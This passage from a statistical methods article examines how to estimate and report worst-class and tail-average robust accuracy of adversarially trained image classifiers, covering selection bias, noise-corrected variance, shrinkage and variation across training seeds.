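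$$1-\big(1-(1-p)^{50}\big)^{200}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.152$$

Taken alone, a worst score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with every class having a true rate of about 15 per cent. For a worst score of 3 out of 50, the same method gives a 90 per cent interval from 1.7 to 26.3 per cent, which covers almost every value a reader might have guessed beforehand.

The other 199 scores carry information too. If every class had a true rate of 25 per cent, a zero would appear in only about 0.01 per cent of test sets. A zero from a model that averages 25 per cent is therefore strong evidence that its classes differ, though it is weaker evidence of how low the lowest true rate is. The overall average also gives an upper bound on the lowest true rate, which cannot exceed the mean of the true rates. For a model that scores 20 per cent overall, that bound is about 20.7 per cent, tighter than the 26.3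 per cent from a worst score of 3. An engineer should choose between the two bounds before seeing the results, because picking the smaller one afterwards would be another form of selection.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) takes a related approach. It computes the lowest subgroup accuracy, the lowest of the subgroups' upper limits, and the lowest of their lower limits. Each limit is 1.64 standard errors from the subgroup's measured accuracy, regardless of the number of subgroups. By the reasoning above, that multiplier is right for a lower bound on the true minimum but too small for an upper bound when there are many subgroups. Both limits also use the normal approximation, which fails for subgroups with few or no correct answers.

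### Corrections for the selected class

These bounds concern the lowest true rate of any class. An engineer may instead want the true rate of the class with the lowest score. In the model with one class at 10 per cent and the rest at 20, that class has an expected score of 5.7 per cent but an average true rate of 18 per cent, because it is usually one of the classes at 20.

Andrews and colleagues develop intervals for this second quantity. Their conditional method accounts for the fact that the selected option beat the runner-up. A class ranks lowest only if it scores below the runner-up, so the method treats its score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's score. When the gap between the two scores is wide, the cut-off hardly matters and the interval is close to the usual one. When the gap is narrow, the data give little information about how far the true rate lies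 from the cut-off, and the interval can become extremely long. A hybrid method limits the length by also using an interval wide enough to cover all the options at once. The paper recommends the hybrid by default, although it guarantees coverage only on average over which option gets selected.

New Orleans, which came last in the noisy ranking above, had an estimated effect on a child's later income rank of −0.39 points per year of childhood, with a standard error of 0.11. The usual interval runs from −0.61 to −0.17, clearly below zero. The next-lowest region was almost tied at −0.38, and the conditional interval for New Orleans runs from −0.52 to 2.86. The hybrid interval, from −0.53 to 0.05, is far shorter but also includes zero.

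These methods assume that the estimates are roughly normal, but an estimate based on 3 survivors out of 50 is not. Ties are also a problem. If 200 classes all have a true robust accuracy of 20 per cent, two or more tie for last place in 45 per cent of test sets, and the conditional method then has no gap between the lowest scores to use. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a selection rule with some randomness built in, which gives shorter intervals than earlier methods, and lists top-ranked models on leaderboards among its uses. Its theory also relies on large samples, so it suits CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class, better than Tiny-ImageNet, with 50.

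### Splitting the test images

Another way to avoid reusing the same noise is to split the test images. The engineer runs the attack on all 50 images of each class, picks the class that scores lowest on 25 of them, and reports that class's score on the other 25. Those other 25 images were not used to choose the class, so their score is an unbiased estimate of that class's true rate.

The split-sample score usually overestimates the worst class's true rate. The class selected on the first half of the images may not be the worst one, and any other class has a true rate at least as high. van Hasselt proves the corresponding result for maxima, where splitting gives estimates that are too low on average and taking the best score gives estimates that are too high. The split-sample score has no such bias when all classes have the same true rate, since any selection is then correct. With 200 classes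 at 20 per cent, it averages exactly 20 per cent, while the plain minimum averages 6.2 per cent.

With one class at 10 per cent and the rest at 20, splitting does worse than the plain minimum. On 25 images per class, with ties broken at random, the weak class comes last only 7 per cent of the time. The second-half score therefore averages

$$0.07\times 10+0.93\times 20=19.3\ \text{per cent}$$

which is 9.3 points too high. The plain minimum is 4.3 points too low. van Hasselt likewise shows that the bias from splitting can be the larger of the two, and reinterprets an older experiment on choosing the settings of a classifier. The data were such that the true error rate was 50 per cent. Reporting the best result gave 41.7 per cent, and a repeated form of splitting called nested cross-validation gave 54.2. The original researchers had blamed the excess over 50 on the slightly smaller training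 sets, whereas van Hasselt attributes it to choosing the wrong settings.

One method underestimates the true minimum on average and the other overestimates it, so the true minimum lies between their expected values. In the example, those values are 5.7 and 19.3 per cent, and the true minimum is 10 per cent. This holds for averages over many test sets, but on a single test set both estimates may be too low or both too high.

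Splitting also halves the number of images per class behind each score, which raises the standard error by about 40 per cent. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some precision, but the lowest-scoring class will often differ between halves, and each choice still uses only 25 images per class. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in their job-training simulations, where choosing the site on half the data lowered the average true benefit of the chosen site by over 25 per cent. For Tiny-ImageNet, splitting makes sense mainly when the engineer wants an unbiased score for one named class and accepts that that class may not be the weakest.

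### Can the worst class be named?

Even with all 50 images, the class with the lowest score is often not the one with the lowest true rate. In the same example, the class at 10 per cent has half the true rate of every other class, but it comes last in only 19 per cent of test sets, again with ties broken at random.

Hung and Fithian prove that a simple test can establish whether the lowest-scoring class is truly the worst. An ordinary two-tailed test compares that class with only the second-lowest, and no correction for the number of classes is needed. When classes have equal numbers of images, the right choice is Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that the two classes' survivors would divide at least this unevenly by chance. At the 5 per cent level, a class with 0 survivors out of 50 can be called the worst only if every other class has at least 6. If it has 3 survivors, every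 other class must have at least 11, or 22 per cent. Few models on Tiny-ImageNet will have a gap that wide between their two weakest classes.

CIFAR-10 has enough test images to identify the worst class when the gap is large enough. In Tian and colleagues' results, cat trails deer by more than five standard errors, so cat is the worst class for that model under that attack. In Pethick and colleagues' baseline, the two weakest classes are only one point apart, about half a standard error, so either could be the worst.

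If the engineer can't tell which class is worst, they can report a set of candidates. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, construct sets that have a chosen probability of containing the option with the lowest true mean. The method is valid for any number of options and any number of ties. When many classes have similar true accuracy, a valid set has to be large.

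A confidence set for a class's rank gives a range for how far from the bottom the class could be. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) builds these sets for political parties in opinion polls. It compares each party with every other, controlling the chance of even one false claim across all the comparisons. If the tests show that $a$ parties are stronger than a given party and $b$ are weaker, its rank among $p$ parties lies between $a+1$ and $p-b$. The tests are exact, which matters for parties with little support. In Greater Melbourne, the exact method put the Green Party in fourth place, while a bootstrap could only place it between third and seventh.

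Fisher's exact test, applied to each pair of classes, can show how many classes are demonstrably stronger than the one with the lowest score. Suppose the lowest-scoring class in Tiny-ImageNet has 3 of its 50 test images survive the attack. If we use the simplest correction and divide the 5 per cent error rate by the 199 comparisons, this class is demonstrably weaker only than classes with at least 18 survivors, or 36 per cent. If 40 of the 200 classes score that high, we can conclude only that the lowest-scoring class is somewhere among the weakest 160.

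### The same weak class in many models

Agreement between models is another kind of evidence. *GF-Score* examined 17 CIFAR-10 models and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 and dog in the other four. Among five ImageNet models, class n04525038 was the weakest in three.

In these results, *GF-Score* averages a certified margin rather than measuring robust accuracy under attack. The margin is zero if the model misclassifies the image and otherwise grows with the model's lead for the correct label over its nearest rival. It gives a guaranteed minimum size for any perturbation that changes the label. The evaluation uses the standard test sets, together with generated images, which implies about 1,000 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The paper's error bound, which covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, is ±0.069 on a scale from 0 to about 1.25. The same formula gives ±0.41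 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 50 images each.

In nine of the CIFAR-10 models, cat is the weakest class by at least 0.054. In the other eight, the gap between the weakest class and the next is 0.015 or less, small enough to be sampling noise, and cat and dog come last in four models each. One of these eight is a tie to three decimal places, which the paper counts as dog. So in all four models where dog comes last, the gap could be noise. The finding that cats are unusually hard holds up well, and it agrees with the attack-based results of Tian, Xu and Zhi and their colleagues.

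The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Three of the five models have the same weakest class, n04525038, which would almost never happen if the weakest of 1,000 classes were determined by independent luck in each model. But all the models were tested on the same images. If the 50 pictures of n04525038 happen to be harder than most pictures of that class, every model will do badly on them, and testing more models will only repeat the error. The class also scores 0.000 in two of the three models, so other classes could be tied with it. Testing on new images of the class would show whether the class itself is hard or only these 50 pictures are.

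## Averages over the worst classes and measures of spread

The worst 20 per cent of classes on Tiny-ImageNet are 40 classes with 2,000 test images in total, so their average score is much less noisy than the score of a single class with 50 images. A researcher can also measure how widely all 200 class scores spread around their mean. Both measures are still biased, because sampling noise pushes the measured rates further apart than the true ones. Figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

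### The average of the tail

Finance has long used the average of the worst outcomes as a measure of risk, under the name conditional value at risk. Applied to the error rates of classes, it is one minus the worst-fraction robust accuracy $\hat p_\alpha$. The same quantity can be written as a minimum over weights. With $m=\alpha K$ classes in the tail,

$$\hat p_\alpha=\min_{q}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\hat p_k\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_k\le\frac1m,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k=1$$

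Here $q_k$ is the share of pictures that come from class $k$. The minimum gives each of the $m$ weakest classes the largest weight allowed, $1/m$. For Tiny-ImageNet and $\alpha=0.2$, the worst-fraction score is therefore the robust accuracy under the least favourable mix of classes in which no class supplies more than one picture in 40.

CFOL, FAAL and CODAT also train against an unfavourable weighting of the classes, but differ in how far they let the weights move from equality. According to Zhi and colleagues, CFOL's limit is directly linked to conditional value at risk, while FAAL and CODAT each use a different statistical distance from equal weights. Training can also target the tail average directly, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pethick and colleagues this raised the worst-20-per-cent score only from 24.0 to 26.8 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for CFOL.

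### Steadier, but still too low

The average of the 40 lowest scores is biased downward for the same reason as the single minimum. It can never exceed the average score of the 40 truly weakest classes, which is unbiased.

The table shows the bias when all 200 classes have a true rate of 20 per cent. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score across test sets.

| Classes in the average | Images | Expected score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
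|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | 50 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Worst 5% (10 classes) | 500 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Worst 10% (20 classes) | 1,000 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Worst 20% (40 classes) | 2,000 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Worst 50% (100 classes) | 5,000 | 15.5 | 0.4 |
| All 200 classes | 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.4 |

The worst-20-per-cent score is 7.6 points too low on average, a bias more than ten times the score's standard deviation, so repeating the evaluation on fresh images would give nearly the same underestimate.

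The random error depends mostly on the total number of images in the average, whereas the bias depends on the number per class. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports the single worst class on CIFAR-10 but the worst 10 per cent of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, partly because those two have so few test images per class. Each figure uses exactly 1,000 images, from one class of 1,000, ten of 100 and twenty of 50 respectively. Yet if every class had a true rate of 20 per cent, the expected scores would be 18.1, 13.3 and 10.7 per cent.

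As with the single minimum, the bias is smaller when the classes' true rates differ. If the true rates follow the beta distribution described below under shrinkage, with a mean of 20 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, the true worst-20-per-cent average is about 7.8 per cent and the expected score is about 6.1 per cent.

The bias therefore does not cancel in a comparison here either. If a new training method brought all these classes to 20 per cent, the true worst-20-per-cent average would rise by 12 points, from 7.8 to 20. The measured average would rise by only about half as much, from 6.1 to 12.4.

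### Tuning on the worst three groups

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *Stylized Meta-Album*, a study without adversarial attacks. They used software to redraw photographs in 20 visual styles, such as "cloud" or "Chinese art". A group is one class in one style, for example one bird species in the cloud style. Each of their 12 datasets has 400 groups, from 20 classes and 20 styles.

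An experiment uses $c$ of the classes and $c$ of the styles, which gives $c^2$ groups. In the training data each class appears mostly in one style, so a model may learn to recognise the style instead of the object. The researchers keep every training image in these dominant groups and only 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images in the others. The validation and test sets are balanced. Half the images go to training, 20 per cent to validation and 30 per cent to testing, and all versions of one photograph stay in the same split.

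To explain why worst-group accuracy falls as groups multiply, the study treats the group accuracies as independent draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives the expected minimum as

$$E[\min]=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln c^2}$$

The direction is right, since adding a group can only lower a minimum. But the formula is an approximation for normally distributed accuracies and a very large number of groups, which the study does not state. With realistic numbers of groups, it exaggerates the fall. For 200 groups with a mean of 20 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the formula gives 1.6 per cent. The exact value is 4.5 per cent for normal draws and 6.2 per cent for counts out of 50 images, as in the table above. The $\sigma$ in the formula also combines sampling noise with real differences between groups, so a falling minimum is not by itself evidence of noise.

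In the experiments, worst-group accuracy came close to zero on the smaller datasets of textures and airplanes as $c$ grew. This made it harder to tune training settings such as the learning rate. Mussard and colleagues used a search that picks each new setting based on earlier results, and those results give little guidance if most settings score zero or the scores are mostly noise. They propose tuning on the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups, which they call Top-M worst-group accuracy.

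They tested the proposal with $M=3$ and a simple training method, SUBG, that discards training images until all groups are the same size. The search maximised average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the average accuracy of the worst three groups on the validation set. The final comparison always used worst-group accuracy on the test set. Each result below is a mean over ten random selections of classes and styles, with five training runs for each. The figure after ± is the reported standard error.

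| Dataset | Groups | Tuned on average accuracy | Tuned on worst group | Tuned on worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 4 | 50.9 ± 4.3 | 52.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 5.0 |
| Airplanes | 16 | 76.4 ± 1.7 | 69.4 ± 2.0 | 70.7 ± 2.7 |
| Airplanes | 64 | 19.8 ± 2.1 | 21.5 ± 1.1 | 22.7 ± 2.3 |
| Birds | 4 | 84.0 ± 2.4 | 84.2 ± 2.3 | 84.9 ± 2.4 |
| Birds | 16 | 92.9 ± 0.6 | 93.5 ± 0.5 | 92.1 ± 0.8 |
| Birds | 64 | 85.3 ± 3.4 | 84.2 ± 3.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
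| Dogs | 4 | 45.2 ± 4.3 | 46.5 ± 4.0 | 48.3 ± 4.0 |
| Dogs | 16 | 53.1 ± 2.7 | 50.1 ± 3.9 | 49.7 ± 3.9 |
| Dogs | 64 | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 34.3 ± 1.4 |
| Plants | 4 | 81.6 ± 0.9 | 78.6 ± 1.6 | 82.5 ± 1.0 |
| Plants | 16 | 80.7 ± 1.5 | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 83.0 ± 0.9 |
| Plants | 64 | 64.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| Aerial scenes | 4 | 65.9 ± 1.9 | 67.0 ± 2.6 | 63.6 ± 3.2 |
| Aerial scenes | 16 | 62.0 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 2.7 | 63.2 ± 2.4 |
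| Aerial scenes | 64 | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 1.2 |
| Textures | 4 | 46.3 ± 5.4 | 54.3 ± 4.7 | 50.1 ± 5.1 |
| Textures | 16 | 30.1 ± 2.9 | 33.3 ± 3.1 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| Textures | 64 | 5.4 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |

With 64 groups, tuning on the worst three groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than tuning on the worst group in five of the six datasets, and was half a point worse on Dogs. The mean gain was 4.0 points, but the gain on Birds was 10 points, and without Birds the mean is 2.8. Only the gains on Birds and Plants are larger than two standard errors. Even plain average accuracy was a better tuning target than worst-group accuracy in four of the six datasets.

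With 16 groups, results improved on three datasets and got slightly worse on three. With four groups, the worst three are all but one of the groups, and the study finds no significant difference from tuning on average accuracy. The five runs on each selection of classes use the same images, so the standard errors may be too small if they were computed over all 50 runs.

The table does not show a steady fall as the number of groups increases, either. With tuning on the worst group, the figure for Birds rose from 84 to 94 per cent and then fell back to 84. The formula holds the model's accuracy and the spread between groups fixed, but both change with the number of groups.

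Mussard and colleagues also found that with 144 groups, no method that ignored style labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any of eight datasets. They suggest that more varied training data reduces bias by itself. It may, but a noisy minimum near zero would also make good and bad methods look alike.

Three of the 64 groups is about 5 per cent, equivalent to ten of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. If all 200 classes had a true robust accuracy of 20 per cent, the three lowest measured accuracies would still have an expected average of only 7.4 per cent. The study therefore supports using a tail average to guide a search, but provides little evidence on whether the average is accurate as a reported score.

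### Gap and variance

The simplest measure of spread is the gap between the best and worst class. On CIFAR-10, Zhi and colleagues found 71.9 per cent robust accuracy for ships and 21.2 for cats, a gap of 50.7 points with a standard error of about 2. On Tiny-ImageNet, sampling noise widens the gap by raising the best score and lowering the worst. If all 200 classes had a true robust accuracy of 20 per cent, the best would score 36.6 per cent on average and the worst 6.2, a gap of about 30 points from noise alone.

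The variance uses every class, and its bias has an exact formula. Write each measured rate as $\hat p_k=p_k+e_k$, where the sampling noise $e_k$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2=p_k(1-p_k)/n$. Let $\bar p$ be the mean of the true rates, and let

$$S^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k-\hat p_{\text{all}})^2,\qquad V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

be the observed and true variances. The sum in $S^2$ equals $\sum_k\hat p_k^2-K\hat p_{\text{all}}^2$. Its expected value is

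$$\sum_k\big(p_k^2+\sigma_k^2\big)-K\Big(\bar p^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\sigma_k^2\Big)=(K-1)V+\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

and dividing by $K-1$ gives

$$E[S^2]=V+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}$$

The observed variance across classes is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. If every class has a true rate of 20 per cent and 50 test images, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, which gives a spurious standard deviation of 5.7 points.

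Since the test results give an estimate of the second term, a researcher can subtract it:

$$\hat V=S^2-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n-1}$$

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the subtracted term exactly unbiased. Lum and colleagues divide by $n$, which changes the term by 2 per cent here. They trace the correction to William Cochran's 1954 work and replace negative results with zero, as is usual.

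Noise matters most when the classes are close together. For a model with a mean rate of 20 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet:

| True standard deviation (points) | Typical observed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 15.9 |

A training method that halved the true spread from 10 points to 5 would appear to reduce it by only a third.

Uncertainty intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap resamples results that already contain sampling noise, and so adds the noise a second time. Lum and colleagues show that a resampled rate has variance

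$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}-\frac{p(1-p)}{n^2}$$

around the true rate, almost twice the original. Subtracting the noise only once from each resample leaves the interval too high. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts an estimate of the full amount.

They checked this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people each, the same group size as on Tiny-ImageNet. When every group had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the nominal 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for both the uncorrected and the singly corrected variance missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 simulations. The doubly corrected intervals contained it 99.7 per cent of the time. When the true accuracies ran evenly from 10 to 90 per cent, the uncorrected, singly corrected and doubly corrected intervals contained the true variance 15.4, 67.6 and 94.9 per cent of the time.

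The choice can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from US census records and compared the share of high earners it identified across racial and age groups, some of them very small. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences between groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

A corrected variance of zero does not prove that the classes are equal. With 200 classes that each have a true rate of 20 per cent, chance moves the observed variance by about 10 per cent from one test set to another, which is enough to hide a true standard deviation of up to about 2 points. If 199 classes had a true rate of 20 per cent and one had a true rate of zero, the standard deviation would be only 1.4 points, so the corrected variance would probably not reveal the class that always fails.

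### Normalised standard deviation

Zhao and colleagues summarise fairness with the normalised standard deviation, or NSD, which they take from an earlier method called Fair-ARD. It is the standard deviation of the class rates divided by their average, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{NSD}=\frac{S}{\hat p_{\text{all}}}$$

Their published values for Tiny-ImageNet need care. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness* gives RSLAD an average clean accuracy of 47.95 per cent, a worst-10-per-cent score of 15.60 and an NSD of 0.194. These figures cannot all be right. The lowest tenth of classes is 32.35 points below the average, so the other nine tenths must average 3.59 points above it. Even if there were no variation within either part, the standard deviation would be

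$$\sqrt{0.1\times32.35^2+0.9\times3.59^2}=10.8\ \text{points}$$

whereas an NSD of 0.194 implies 9.3 points. The extended version, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, has the same averages but an NSD of 0.388, which is arithmetically possible. Seven of the eight NSDs that both versions give for RSLAD and ABSLD are exactly twice as large in the later one. The calculations below therefore use the later values.

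For results under PGD, the noise correction gives:

| Method | Average (%) | Observed SD (points) | Corrected SD (points) | Published NSD | Corrected NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 24.7 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 0.668 | 0.627 |
| ABSLD | 23.4 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 0.626 | 0.577 |

Noise adds only about one point to each standard deviation, because the classes differ so much. Correcting for it slightly increases ABSLD's advantage, from 1.8 points to 2.0. Each standard deviation has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, so the choice of test images probably does not explain the difference between these two models. It is less certain that the methods themselves cause the difference, since Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once.

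Dividing by the average also means that NSD can rise while the classes move closer together. From clean images to AutoAttack, RSLAD's NSD more than doubles, from 0.388 to 0.830, even though its standard deviation falls from 18.6 to 15.6 points, because the average falls proportionally more. The division also magnifies noise in weak models. With 50 images per class, sampling noise alone produces an NSD of 0.14 when every class has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, 0.28 at 20 per cent, and 0.62 at 5 per cent. Publishing the average and the corrected standard deviation separately shows whether a change comes from the average or the spread.

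### Shrinkage

A researcher who has estimated the true spread can use it to improve the estimate for each class. A very low score is probably bad luck if the classes hardly differ, but is more likely to be real if they differ a lot. Shrinkage applies this reasoning by moving every measured rate part of the way toward the overall average.

The usual model for survivor counts is the beta-binomial. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and that each count $X_k$ is then binomial:

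$$p_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a,b),\qquad X_k\mid p_k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p_k)$$

Given the count, the expected true rate is

$$E[p_k\mid X_k]=\frac{a+X_k}{a+b+n}=w\,\hat p_k+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+a+b}$$

where $\mu=a/(a+b)$ is the average of the distribution. The parameters act like extra test images, $a$ that survive the attack and $b$ that do not. The researcher can set $\mu$ to the measured average and obtain the sum of the parameters from the corrected variance:

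$$a+b=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\hat V}-1$$

For a model with an average of 20 per cent and a corrected standard deviation of 10 points, $a+b=0.16/0.01-1=15$, so $a=3$ and $b=12$. If 3 of 50 teapot images survive, the measured rate is 6 per cent and the shrunken rate is (3 + 3)/(15 + 50) = 9.2 per cent. Under the beta model, the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 3.5 and 17.3 per cent. The Wilson interval, which ignores the other classes, runs from 2.1 to 16.2 per cent.

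If the beta distribution is right, this estimate needs no further correction for selection, because classes with 3 survivors have an average true rate of 9.2 per cent whether or not they came last. If all the classes have the same true rate, the corrected variance will be close to zero and every estimate will move nearly all the way to the average, which is the correct value in that case.

When every class has the same number of images, shrinkage does not change which class ranks last, because it moves every score by the same rule. A worst-fraction score computed from the shrunken rates is not a reliable estimate of the true one. In the same example, the 40 lowest-scoring classes have an average score of 6.1 per cent and an average shrunken rate of 9.3 per cent. The shrunken average correctly estimates the true average for those 40 classes, but it is higher than the 7.8 per cent average of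 the 40 truly worst classes, because some of those did not score among the lowest 40. A researcher could estimate the 7.8 per cent figure from the tail of the fitted beta curve if the curve's shape is right.

Shrinkage can hide a class that really is bad when that class does not fit the pattern of the others. Suppose the corrected standard deviation is 5 points. Then $a=12.6$ and $b=50.4$, and a class with 0 survivors out of 50 gets an estimate of 12.6/113 = 11 per cent. If the attack would succeed on every image of that class, not only the 50 tested, the true rate is zero and the estimate is 11 points too high.

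A count of zero is a warning sign in this case, because under the fitted model one should appear among the 200 classes in only about 6 per cent of test sets. A researcher who sees one should doubt the beta curve for that class and test the class on more images before relying on the shrunken estimate. A bad class with a low but nonzero count gives a weaker warning, or none.

### Choosing the fraction

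Averaging over a larger fraction of the worst classes gives a steadier score but makes a single failing class harder to see. In the table, 200 classes each start with a true rate of 20 per cent, and one then falls to zero.

| Classes in the average | Expected score before (%) | Expected score after (%) | Standard deviation before (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Worst 5% | 9.3 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
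| Worst 10% | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Worst 20% | 12.4 | 12.0 | 0.6 |

The worst-class score drops to zero, which would happen by chance in only 0.3 per cent of test sets if all classes were equal. The worst-20-per-cent score drops by less than its standard deviation, so a reader would not notice the change.

By contrast, a broad improvement is easier to detect with the worst-20-per-cent score than with the worst-class score. If every class rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the expected worst-20-per-cent score rises from 12.4 to 16.7, about seven standard deviations, while the expected worst-class score rises from 6.2 to 9.6, about two.

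The average over the worst 10 or 20 per cent of classes is therefore the better main measure for comparing training methods on Tiny-ImageNet, provided that researchers fix the fraction before they see any results. The worst-class score is still useful for detecting complete failure in a class, mainly in models whose other classes do well. For a model like RSLAD under AutoAttack, where at least 11 classes had no survivors, the worst-class score is zero, and the number of classes with no survivors gives more information.

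## Variation between training runs and between checkpoints

So far the model has been fixed and only the test images have varied. But a comparison of CFOL with FRL is about training methods, and a method produces a slightly different model each time it runs, because the random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. The result also depends on which checkpoint is saved, such as epoch 108 or epoch 110. The true rate of a class therefore varies from model to model, and this variation adds to the sampling noise.

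Which of the two matters depends on whether the aim is to evaluate a trained model or a learning algorithm, a distinction drawn in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026). An engineer about to deploy one model needs to know how good that model is, so other seeds are irrelevant, whereas a researcher who recommends a method needs to know how good its models are on average. As before, figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

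### Splitting the variance

Take one class and one training method. Each training run gives a model with its own true rate $p$, and a test on $n$ images gives a measured rate $\hat p$. Over fresh runs and fresh images, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\underbrace{E\!\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right]}_{\text{image sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{training variation}}$$

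Adding test images reduces the noise from image sampling but does not change the variation between training runs or checkpoints. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals account only for image sampling because they are computed for a fixed model.

Error bars over seeds are harder to interpret. A researcher typically trains three models with different seeds, tests them all on the same images and reports the standard deviation of the three scores. If those images are unusually hard, all three scores are lower, but the standard deviation does not reflect this.

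Let $r_i$ be the share of training runs whose model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack, and let $\bar p$ be its average over all possible images of the class. Apart from a negligible correction, the image-sampling variance then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}=\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{n}}_{\text{shared by all runs}}+\underbrace{\frac{E[r(1-r)]}{n}}_{\text{specific to each run}}$$

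An image that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, contributes only to the shared part. The spread between seeds includes the training variation and the run-specific part, but not the shared part.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the data to measure these parts for ordinary accuracy, without an attack. Jordan trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Jordan also divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images. Jordan estimates that the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

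The binomial standard error for 94.42 per cent of 10,000 images is 0.23 points. The run-specific part, from Jordan's image-by-image results, is 0.145 points, which leaves $\sqrt{0.230^2-0.145^2}=0.18$ points for the shared part. About 60 per cent of the image-sampling variance was thus common to all the runs. The spread between seeds was therefore more than four times as large as the real differences between models, yet it omitted most of the error due to the choice of test images.

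*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that, over 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, accuracies of 90.5 and 91.0 per cent were about equally common, and concluded that the seed alone could explain a half-point difference. According to Jordan's analysis, most of such a difference would disappear on new test images.

Jordan found two exceptions where the models really did differ: when training was unstable and when the test images were unlike the training images. The evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that worst-class robust accuracy is a third exception.

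### Swings between neighbouring epochs

*CFA* tracked a CIFAR-10 model through ordinary adversarial training. Between epochs 101 and 120, worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while overall robust accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Overall robust accuracy peaked at 53.2 per cent at epoch 108, when worst-class robust accuracy was 23.5 per cent. At epoch 110, overall robust accuracy was 52.6 per cent and worst-class robust accuracy was 28.1 per cent.

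With 1,000 test images per class, sampling noise cannot explain swings of 10 points. The worst class may not be the same one in both epochs, but whichever class came last in the lower-scoring epoch must have scored at least 10 points higher in the other. Suppose it went from 20 to 30 per cent. Even if the two epochs had faced separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be

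$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{1000}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{1000}}=1.9\ \text{points}$$

so the swing is more than five standard errors. Testing both epochs on the same images makes the noise smaller still, because the shared part cancels. The 4.6-point difference between epochs 108 and 110 is about 2.4 standard errors by the same calculation. That is weaker evidence, especially for a pair of epochs picked out as an example.

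Such a swing can easily go unnoticed in an average over ten classes. If one class moves by 10 points and the others don't change, the average moves by 1 point. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it would move by 0.05 points.

Between epochs 108 and 110, the class that had been worst gained at least 4.6 points while the average over all ten classes fell by 0.6, so the other nine must have lost about 1.2 points on average. This fits the finding by Tian and colleagues that most confusions under attack are between similar classes. For example, a small shift in the network's decision boundary between cats and dogs would raise accuracy on one class and lower it on the other.

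Training methods that target the weakest class could make the swings worse. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, report that when training puts all its weight on the current worst class, the other classes deteriorate until one of them becomes the worst and the weight shifts to it. In their experiments, which did not involve attacks, accuracy kept oscillating. Their method therefore keeps some weight on every class, and CFOL similarly draws half its training images evenly from all classes. CFA instead smooths the swings by averaging the network's weights over epochs, using validation data.

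### Differences between seeds

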